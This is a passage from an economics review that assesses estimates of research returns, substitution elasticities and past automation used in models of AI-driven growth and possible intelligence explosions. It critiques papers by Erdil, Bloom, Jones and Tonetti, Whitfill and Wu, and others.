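The number of computers was fixed in that example. If machines also produce goods, the economy can build more machines, and growth can accelerate at a much lower r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, combine the idea production function with a simple economy in which capital does the research:

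Y = A K^α

K is the stock of capital, and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Steady growth requires capital and output to grow at the same rate, so g_K = g_A + α g_K. The idea production function requires g_A = r g_K. Both can hold only if r + α = 1. Growth accelerates to a singularity if the sum is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If α is 0.4, roughly capital's share of income today, r has to exceed 0.6 for growth to accelerate.

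If capital can do every task, α is 1 and any positive r is enough. Capital then grows at the rate sA − d, like the self-copying machines described earlier. If saving is high enough to make this rate positive, research input grows along with capital, and the resulting rise in A speeds up both. With s at 30 percent, d at 6 percent and A at 0.4, capital grows by 6 percent a year. When A doubles, capital grows by 18 percent a year, and when A doubles again, by 42 percent.

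This works for any φ below 1. If r is one third, each doubling of A eventually takes eight times as much research as the last, but the growing capital stock supplies it. A low r delays the explosion without preventing it. Anyone who accepts that machines will do all the work in factories and laboratories has therefore accepted most of the conclusion, and the evidence on r mainly affects the predicted date.

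Korinek and colleagues show how much the premise matters. They use the same kind of research equation but leave the physical tasks in research to people. New ideas from AI then raise labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the scenario where GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year.

Economies in which AI improves both its own software and its chips fall between these cases. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) considers each feedback loop separately. It estimates r at around 1 for software, about 4 for chip design, and above 1 for chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and may also improve their own design. It gives the software loop a 50 percent chance that it could sustain acceleration alone, the chip design loop 65 percent, and the chip production loop 80 percent. When several loops operate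 together, the paper adds their values of r, which is a shortcut for the full condition derived in a later model of innovation networks.

The figure of 4 for chip design shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. The calculation starts from a historical estimate of 5, takes 60 percent of it because people supply only part of the research input, and doubles the result because better chips also allow better models. It then reduces the resulting 6 to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Each step is reasonable, but none includes a measure of its error.

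### Research and productivity in the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known estimate for an entire economy. They compared the growth of an output, such as chip density, crop yields or total factor productivity, with the number of researchers working on it. If the same growth takes more and more researchers, research productivity has fallen. For the US economy, they estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing total investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers.

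Erdil and colleagues report that, in these data, research input grew by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while productivity grew by 1.41 percent. Dividing productivity growth by input growth gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method, comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in technology. With λ set to 1, this gives a 1−φ of about 3.1, or an r of 0.32. If automated research on a fixed number of machines had these exponents, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the last.

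Estimates of r are much higher for computer chips. Bloom and his co-authors found that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, a steep fall in research productivity. But density doubled about 21 times over that period while research input doubled about four times, so r is roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. So ideas can get harder to find even in a field where r is far above the threshold. The estimate for the whole economy averages over fields whose values of r differ by more than a factor of ten, and a modeller has to decide which of them automated research will resemble.

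Both sides of the ratio are hard to measure. A college graduate in 1949 was a different worker from one in 2015, and the last people an expanding field hires may be less able than its average researcher. If the true research input grew by only 3 percent a year, the same productivity record would imply an r of 0.47. Critics led by Alexey Guzey argued in 2021 that the findings depend on the chosen measure of input, especially for chips. Bloom and his co-authors knew of the problem and left out the falling price of light, a well-documented series, because they couldn't tell which research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count. They reported the cases they were most confident in, which is sensible but may not give a representative sample of research.

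Total factor productivity is no easier to measure, because economists infer it from a model of the economy. If they attribute some growth to resources moving to better uses, they attribute less to ideas and so estimate a lower r. For China between 1978 and 2004, two respected sources put productivity growth at 3.6 percent a year and at about zero, mainly because their estimates of China's output in 1978 differ.

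Even perfect measurements might not separate λ from 1−φ. Separating them requires periods in which research input grew unusually fast or slowly compared with technology, but in the US data the two series rise together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1−ρ², which is about 0.05 here. The 67 yearly observations therefore provide roughly as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

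Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the equation with random disturbances to these data. Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for 1−φ (standard error 2.51). They estimated the ratio of λ to 1−φ much more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but only after excluding negative values of λ. They also couldn't reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that research has no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in research drove US productivity must believe it for other reasons. However, with so little independent variation in the data, the test would probably have failed to reject zero even if research did have an effect.

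Older attempts to estimate the exponents separately gave results that vary as widely as those of the growth regressions. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates several, mostly based on patents. The exponent on research labour runs from 0.10 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing ideas, φ, from 0.02 to 1.44. Different equations in a single study, by Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000), gave values of φ from 0.02 to 1.19. The results of Bloom and his co-authors imply a φ of −2.1, far below this range. A φ above 1 would make growth explode even with a constant number of human researchers, so the estimates above 1 can't describe the long run.

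### A rival explanation of the same trends

Steady productivity growth despite ever more research does not have to mean that ideas are getting harder to find. The research equation used so far belongs to the semi-endogenous family, which grew out of a test that Charles Jones published in 1995. A second family, called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, holds that a larger economy has more products and spreads its researchers across them. In a simple version,

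g_A = ν (R/Q)^λ

where Q is the number of products. If research and the number of products both grow by 3 percent a year, each product gets the same attention as before, and technology grows at a constant rate. Past discoveries don't make new ones harder to find, so φ is in effect 1.

Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt argued in 2007 that long-run US trends fit this account better than the semi-endogenous one, and Jakob Madsen reached a similar conclusion from international data in 2008. Much depends on how research is measured. Formal research and development has been a fairly stable share of US output since the 1960s, which fits the Schumpeterian account. The broader measure that Bloom and his co-authors used grew faster than the economy. Under the Schumpeterian account, this should have raised research per product and therefore productivity growth, but productivity growth did not rise.

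The two theories imply different effects from AI. Suppose AI permanently raised research input tenfold while the number of products stayed the same. In one theory, with an r of 0.32, technology would eventually be about twice as high as otherwise, and growth would return to its old rate. In the other, the Schumpeterian theory, growth would be permanently higher. If AI research then kept expanding in proportion to A, growth would accelerate in this theory for any positive λ. But if the number of products grew as fast as the AI workforce, even fully automated research would produce no acceleration. Historical data offer little evidence on whether products would keep pace, because no economy has yet been able to expand its research workforce much faster than its range of products.

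### Returns to research on software

Most arguments for a rapid acceleration concern AI software, and economy-wide productivity may be a poor guide to software progress. Researchers usually measure that progress by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteer developers test proposed changes on a shared network. They measured research input by the number of tests per day, and output by improvements in playing strength, converted into savings in computing power.

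Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, so the ratio of the two puts r at about 2.4. The full model, fitted to 255 observations, gives 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The ratio is reliable only once both growth rates have settled, and Stockfish's had not. With the fitted exponents, 23 percent growth in testing would eventually support only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. The data also include a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Unlike the US productivity data, the chess data show a significant effect of research on progress (p = 0.004). But they don't rule out an r of 1, and testing may have increased because progress looked promising.

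The same study had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. It measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

| Software | Time to double efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
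| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians lie above 1, but only one interval excludes values below 1. The intervals also depend on the assumptions that the equation is right and that the author counts measure research effort, and one data point per field is too few to check either. Under the starting assumptions, research and efficiency typically grow steadily together, which did not happen for Stockfish.

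Eth and Davidson build on these numbers, giving most weight to the value of 1.4 for computer vision. They add a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, which they get by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by 7 percent growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Measures of efficiency leave out some progress, such as improvements made after a model's main training and abilities that no earlier model had. Eth and Davidson think including each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, and they arrive at a range of 1 to 4.

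They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the evidence comes from years in which computing power grew rapidly. More computing power allows more experiments, and some new algorithms work only at scales that were previously impossible. If the number of computers stopped growing, progress from these sources might end. This adjustment is a judgement, like the two that raised the figure, and it moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same difficulty and also points out that most estimates of r concern the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one.

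Experiments support the worry about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares older and newer training methods at different amounts of computing power. An influential earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of roughly 3,400-fold, and at small scales the gain may be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. A 22,000-fold gain is more than 14 doublings and a 20-fold gain is just over four, so with the same research effort in the denominator, r would be more than three times as high at the large scale as at the small one.

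### Whether researchers can make up for computing power

How much a fixed stock of computers would hold back AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing power used for experiments. If it is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If it is below 1, a million AI researchers sharing the same computers would soon be waiting for results. Accelerating progress without limit would then require φ above 1, and r above 1 would no longer be enough.

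*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at leading AI companies. It uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how these companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should have responded by using much more computing power per person.

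In the first version of their equation the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers and computing power are good substitutes. The second version accounts for the growing size of models, since a useful experiment may need to be close to the scale of the latest one. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages even as computing power got cheaper. Controlling for the computing power used in training lowers the elasticity to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. One additional control moves the estimate across the threshold, much as adding investment changed the trade coefficient in the four-country example.

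Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The second version's estimate does stay close to zero or below it in all of them. The first version's estimate is 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and 2.30 with DeepMind alone, but it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. The margin of error around 0.89 includes 1, so the finding that labour and computing power are substitutes depends on how that price is calculated as well as on the missing control.

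The weakest input is the computing power used for research, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio were constant, getting it wrong would not bias the results, but a changing ratio would bias both. The problem would be especially serious in the second version, where a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments per year never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 percent into experiments. The ratios implied by the two sources differ by a factor of 27, though the sources may define research differently.

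### Recent estimates and the data behind them

Cunningham and his co-authors treat r as one of three factors whose product must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The other two are how strongly more capable models raise research effort, and how strongly more efficient algorithms raise capability. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, and calculate that the condition would be met if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, and the figure has been rising. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore think that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, but they do not rule it out for the near future.

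The data they collect are consistent with a wide range of values for r. Suppose that staff at the leading companies grows 2.5-fold a year, that their stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, and that staff accounts for a third of research spending. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as one well-known estimate suggests, r is almost exactly 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. Leaving chips out of research input, as most estimates of r do, raises the central value from 1 to about 1.2.

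Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating all AI research labour as one quantity. In the standard model, enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher, and enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. Capability determines which tasks AI can perform, and efficiency determines how much work a computer does on them. In this model, research accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks left to humans hold research back, and if efficiency lags, a fixed number of computers must be spread over ever more tasks.

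This gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The capability value also depends on the assumption that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as a set of 96 software and research tasks. In that set, each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

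Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affects the estimate of r more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli pools four sources for this rate. One tracks the price of running models at a fixed level of performance and would give an r of 1.36 on its own. Another counts only the gains in training efficiency that do not depend on scale and would give 0.10. To get his central value of 1.07, he takes a weighted combination of sources that measure different things, and he divides efficiency growth from one period by staff growth from another.

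Estimates of algorithmic progress may be less reliable for the newest models than for older ones. Outsiders infer this progress by comparing a model's performance with their estimate of the computing power used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of computing power are uncertain for models released since 2024. An analyst who overestimates computing power credits it with gains that came from better algorithms. If efficiency appears to have tripled each year for three years, but the estimate of computing power for the latest model is three times the true figure, efficiency actually rose more than fourfold each year. In the example above, r would rise from 1 to about 1.3.

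Research input has also become harder to count. Tadepalli notes that AI companies report that their own systems already speed up their research. If AI systems did much of the research, a calculation that counts only human staff would understate research input and overstate r. To correct it, economists would need to know how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers, and Cunningham and his co-authors found no public data on that.

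## Estimates of task substitution and past automation

High returns to research raise output quickly only if better technology helps with most of the economy's tasks. If it transforms only some tasks, total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Most values of σ in AI growth models come from estimates of other kinds of substitution, such as how easily firms replace workers with machines or one occupation with another.

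### What infinite productivity at some tasks would be worth

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula that shows how much depends on σ. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, while nothing changes in the other tasks. Output then rises by the factor

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This follows from the task equation. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for the improved tasks shrinks to zero as their output goes to infinity. The remaining terms make up a fraction 1−s of the old sum, because each task's fraction of the sum equals its share of costs. Raising 1−s to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the formula.

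| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | All but 5% of costs (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8,000 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The figure of one third for cognitive work is based on the assumption that it earns half of all labour income. If AI becomes infinitely good at all cognitive work, output could more than triple or rise by 14 percent, depending on σ. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, it rises by just under 20 percent.

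These are one-time gains. A 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward. The formula also assumes that no worker changes tasks. If workers displaced from the cognitive tasks moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be a factor of 2 instead of 1.5.

The effect of AI on jobs also depends on σ. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI that helps people with a task reduces the labour needed per unit, but it also makes the task cheaper, so firms want more of it. At σ = 0.5, the extra demand absorbs half of the labour saved, and the other half has to move to different work. At σ = 0.3, 70 percent has to move. If σ were above 1, firms would hire more people for the task.

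### Inferring σ from capital and labour

Jones and Tonetti infer their value of 0.3 from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms can spend less on labour in two ways. They can shift towards tasks that machines already do, with σ determining how easily, and they can use machines for some tasks that people used to do. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour reflects both responses, so in this model it is an upper limit for σ. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young, as well as a literature survey with a preferred estimate of 0.3.

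The upper limit depends on their assumption that a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any single task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on their paper, suggests that people and machines may do many tasks jointly. If people and machines complement each other within tasks, the elasticity between capital and labour is an average of weak substitution within tasks and possibly stronger substitution across them, so σ could be higher than the measured elasticity.

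In the model in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* (Martinez, 2019), the elasticity also depends on how automation technology is distributed across firms. It could therefore change as AI spreads, even if tasks remained as hard to substitute as before.

Korinek, Charles Jones and their colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which goes back to Humlum's work on three occupation groups. They acknowledge that published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and mention work on occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel. For narrower tasks, the elasticity could be higher or lower. It could be higher between two kinds of clerical work, which may replace each other easily, and lower between anaesthesia and surgery, since more anaesthesia can't make up for a missing surgeon.

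### Why a long record does not identify σ

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed in 1978 that, even with perfect data on an economy's output, inputs, wages and returns to capital, researchers cannot determine both the elasticity of substitution and the direction of technical change (whether technology raises the productivity of capital or labour more). To estimate both, they have to assume limits on how technology could have changed.

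The common case with a constant elasticity shows why. Let A be the productivity of labour, B the productivity of capital, and s_K and s_L their shares of income. Then

growth of s_K/s_L = ((σ−1)/σ) · [(g_B − g_A) + (g_K − g_L)]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and each g is a growth rate. The data give the left-hand side and g_K − g_L (the growth of capital per worker), which leaves one equation with two unknowns, σ and g_B − g_A.

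Suppose capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year and the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows by 1 percent. If σ is 2, these figures imply that technology improves capital and labour equally fast. If σ is 0.5, they imply that labour's productivity grows three percentage points faster than capital's. Both accounts fit every year of the record exactly, even though machines replace workers easily only in the first account.

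Many researchers estimate σ from fluctuations in capital per worker by assuming that g_B − g_A is constant over time. This assumption fails if inventors respond to expensive labour by looking for ways to save it. Others compare factories that face different wages but have access to the same technology, and they need further assumptions to extend their results to the whole economy. Both kinds of estimate therefore depend partly on assumptions about how technology changes. AI could well alter the direction of technical change, so these assumptions may matter even more for forecasts than they did for estimates of the past.

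Published estimates may also be too high on average, because negative elasticities make no sense in the theory and are less likely to be published. An economist with noisy data who gets −0.3 will probably look for a mistake, while one who gets an equally mistaken 1.5 may publish it. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Sebastian Gechert and three co-authors analyzed more than 3,000 estimates from 121 studies. The average published estimate was 0.9. After correcting for publication bias and questionable methods, they arrived at 0.3. Like the growth economists, they used model averaging to decide which features of a study affected its estimate.

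Publication bias accounted for at least half of the drop from 0.9 to 0.3. The rest came from discounting certain kinds of study, including those that compare countries, so the final number depends on a judgement about methods. Jones and Tonetti cited this survey for a typical estimate of about 0.5 in January 2026, and for 0.3 in March. The correction matters a great deal, because if σ were 0.9, infinite productivity in cognitive work would multiply output by 38.

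### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

Given a value for σ, Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past US growth came from automation. They use official data on output, capital, labour and income shares for private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. They want to find the machines' lead, meaning how much faster machines have improved at their tasks than people have at theirs.

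Nobody records productivity task by task, so they infer the lead indirectly. When machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Because every task is essential, this strengthens the weak links and raises measured labour productivity, even if no worker has become better at anything. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the effect adds at least x/(1−σ) to the growth of labour productivity, g_A. Subtracting it leaves an upper bound on baseline growth, which comes from people improving and from sources unrelated to automation:

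baseline growth ≤ g_A − x/(1−σ)

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth equals baseline growth plus the machines' lead multiplied by capital's share of income, s_K. This gives a lower bound on the lead:

machines' lead ≥ (TFP growth − [g_A − x/(1−σ)]) / s_K

For private business, g_A is 2.3 percent a year and x is 1.7 percent. With σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for about 2.4 percentage points, more than the total growth in labour productivity, so baseline growth is at most −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Using unrounded figures, the machines' lead is therefore at least 3.6 points a year.

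The bounds rely on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Arithmetic takes people a lot of time, so machines took it over early, while walking and seeing are easy for people but difficult for machines.

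The assumption that newly automated tasks used as much labour as the average remaining task is plausible for many past cases, but the results are sensitive to it. If they used only half as much, the automation term would be half as large, just as if x were halved. Jones and Tonetti note that future work could test the assumption with data.

They call their measurement of x "heroic". They asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for and summarises sources, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that already existed around 1950. The tool then estimated what fraction of each task machines performed in selected years, and the average across tasks is the automated share. In private business, this share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

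A fairly small error in these labels would change x a lot, because x depends on the share of tasks left to people. If the true figure for 2023 were 64 percent instead of 81, the average automation rate since 1950 would be half as high. Because every task counts equally, the result also depends on how the model divides up the work, so listing management as ten tasks instead of one would change the automated share.

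Requiring every task to have existed in 1950 may also bias the share upwards, since it leaves out newer work such as maintaining websites. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task. They say they tried a model with new tasks, which gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated.

The January draft opens with a disclaimer that the use of ChatGPT is the key "weak link" in the results. The plan is to repeat the labelling many times to calculate margins of error. Repetition would reveal random variation but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Comparing the labels with independent measures would be more informative, and Martinez has constructed such a measure of the tasks US workers perform.

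### What the accounting finds

| Sector | TFP growth, % a year | Automation rate, % a year | Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost without further automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
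| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows an imaginary history in which machines keep improving but take over no further tasks after 1950, or after 1987 in the four industries. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks' share of costs would have fallen because the other tasks were scarce. In private business, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

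This calculation assumes that machines and people would have improved at their actual rates in the imaginary history. Jones and Tonetti concede that research effort would presumably have shifted. If inventors had been unable to automate more tasks, they might have worked on tools that make people better at the remaining tasks, which would have made the loss smaller.

How much growth came from automation also depends on how automation is defined. Jones and Tonetti show that the switch from people to machines contributes nothing by itself, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. The longer the period over which those later improvements count as automation, the larger its contribution. This is the main reason why a freeze in 1950 removes a larger share of growth in private business than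 a freeze in 1987 removes in the individual industries. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports their estimate that around half of growth came from automation.

The estimate for retail trade shows how the method can magnify errors. Machines appear to have improved relative to people nearly as fast in retail as in the computer industry. But the formula divides by capital's share of income, which is only 20 percent in retail, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by five.

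Jones and Liu (Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not Charles Jones) use similar industry data to study another question, and they get a different result for machines. They assume that workers' productivity at each task is constant and that all growth comes from automation and better machines. Under those assumptions, the average productivity of machines at their tasks in manufacturing has grown little since 1960.

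### How the results change with σ and the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti repeat their calculations with other values of σ, and with an automation rate half as high as the language model's labels imply.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth in private business (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead in private business (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
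| Machines' lead in computers (at least) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Machines' lead in software (at least) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |
| Growth lost without further automation, private business (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

Halving the automation rate removes nearly all of the result for private business. Baseline growth could then account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and the lower bound on the lead of machines over people falls to 0.1 points a year. The paper gives no figure for lost growth in this case, but its formula implies a lower bound of less than 5 percent, compared with 87 percent in the main calculation. The true values could still be high, since these are only lower bounds, but the data would no longer show that automation drove growth.

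A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen by about 0.4 percent a year if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The corresponding baseline of −0.9 percent a year means that the combined contribution of people and all other sources of productivity fell by almost half over 73 years. Jones and Tonetti suggest that resources may have moved to less productive uses, but a decline that large is hard to believe. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, the baseline is −4.3 percent a year when σ is 0.75, a cumulative fall of about 96 percent.

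These implausible baselines are some evidence that σ is low, but only if the automation rate is right. With the rate from the language model, the upper bound on baseline growth is negative when σ exceeds about 0.28. With half that rate, it stays positive until σ reaches about 0.65. σ and the automation rate x affect the bounds almost entirely through the ratio x/(1−σ), much as λ and 1−φ enter the returns to research. The slides report identical results for σ = 0 with the full automation rate and for σ = 0.5 with half of it. Better evidence on either σ or x would therefore help determine the other.

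The choice of σ has already changed the headline result once. In January, Jones and Tonetti reported that machines had improved at least 5 points a year faster than people, and Balsinde's summary repeats a figure of 5 percent. In the March draft, the automation rates were the same, but the bound fell to 3 points because the authors had lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti warn in both drafts that the numbers are preliminary. They also use parameters from this calculation to project future growth, so those projections are uncertain too.

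### The falling income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also defend a σ below 1 with evidence on computers. Computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Meanwhile, computing power grew enormously. A modern chip has some 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper. With σ below 1, its price falls faster than its use rises, so its share of income shrinks.

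The growth record supports the same conclusion. Suppose computers do tasks that accounted for 4 percent of costs, and their output of those tasks rose a millionfold. With σ = 2, the task equation implies that total output rose more than 1,600-fold from this alone, which did not happen. With σ = 0.9 the gain is 33 percent, with σ = 0.5 about 4 percent, and with σ = 0.3 about 2 percent. Any of these smaller gains, spread over fifty years, is compatible with US growth. This is good evidence against a σ well above 1, but it can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.9, even though those values have enormously different implications for AI.

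Computers' income share alone can't identify σ, because it also depends on which tasks computers perform. Better computers lower the share when σ is below 1, but giving computers new tasks raises it. Suppose computing power per unit of output rose tenfold after 2000. With σ = 0.5 and a fixed set of tasks, the share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to 0.43 percent. It fell only to 3.0 percent, which could mean that computers took over many new tasks, or that σ is closer to 0.87.

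Computers may also have had a large effect on who earns what, despite their small share of income. Eden and Gaggl (2017) use a calibrated model to estimate that automation by information and communication technology can account for half of the decline in labour's share of income.

Jones adds examples in which one weak part limited the whole, such as the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He also points out that radiologists remain in demand after a decade of software that reads scans, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones chose these examples to illustrate complementarity, so they are weak evidence of its average strength across the economy.

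### What the critics dispute

The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives the σ in Jones and Tonetti's model as 0.2, but argues that its value stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. If machines can do every task, an economy can build more of them wherever they are scarce. The argument is mostly right, but σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or land holds back the rest of the economy, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

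The larger disagreement is over the speed of automation. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, the share of tasks left to people would halve by about 2064. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The historical rate neither refutes nor supports a forecast that AI will automate tasks faster than in the past, so the case for that forecast has to come from evidence about AI and robots.

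*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* asks whether parameters from the past forty years or more will remain valid as AI advances, a concern similar to the complaint that a growth regression's coefficient need not hold in every country. The essay also objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at bottlenecks. Companies had those reasons in the past too, so the historical automation rate already includes their effect. The objection is stronger if AI makes it easier to direct research at whatever task is holding output back, but the historical data can't show whether it does.

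σ may also change as the economy does. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an economy that combines accounting and bricklaying, each of which uses both of the available inputs. If one input becomes abundant, firms can at first use more of it where it easily replaces the other. As that becomes cheap, a growing share of costs goes to the work where replacement is hard, and the overall elasticity can fall. An estimate from decades of moderate changes in wages and machine prices could then be too high for an economy with almost unlimited AI.

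## Simulations of AI-driven growth and their sensitivity to assumptions

Economists can disagree tenfold about AI even when they use the same equation. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years by multiplying four numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and put their own numbers into the same formula:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × fraction worth automating × cost saving × labour share

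The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. Firms would find it profitable to automate only a fraction of those tasks, and would save some percentage of the labour cost on each. Multiplying by the labour share converts this into a saving on total cost. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center. The last column divides the gap between the forecasts among the inputs in proportion to the logarithm of each ratio, because the inputs are multiplied together.

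| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Fraction worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.84% | 10.3 | |

If the forecasts used the same exposed share but kept their other assumptions, they would differ by a factor of 3.4. The labour share depends least on judgements about AI, and it accounts for almost none of the gap between the forecasts.

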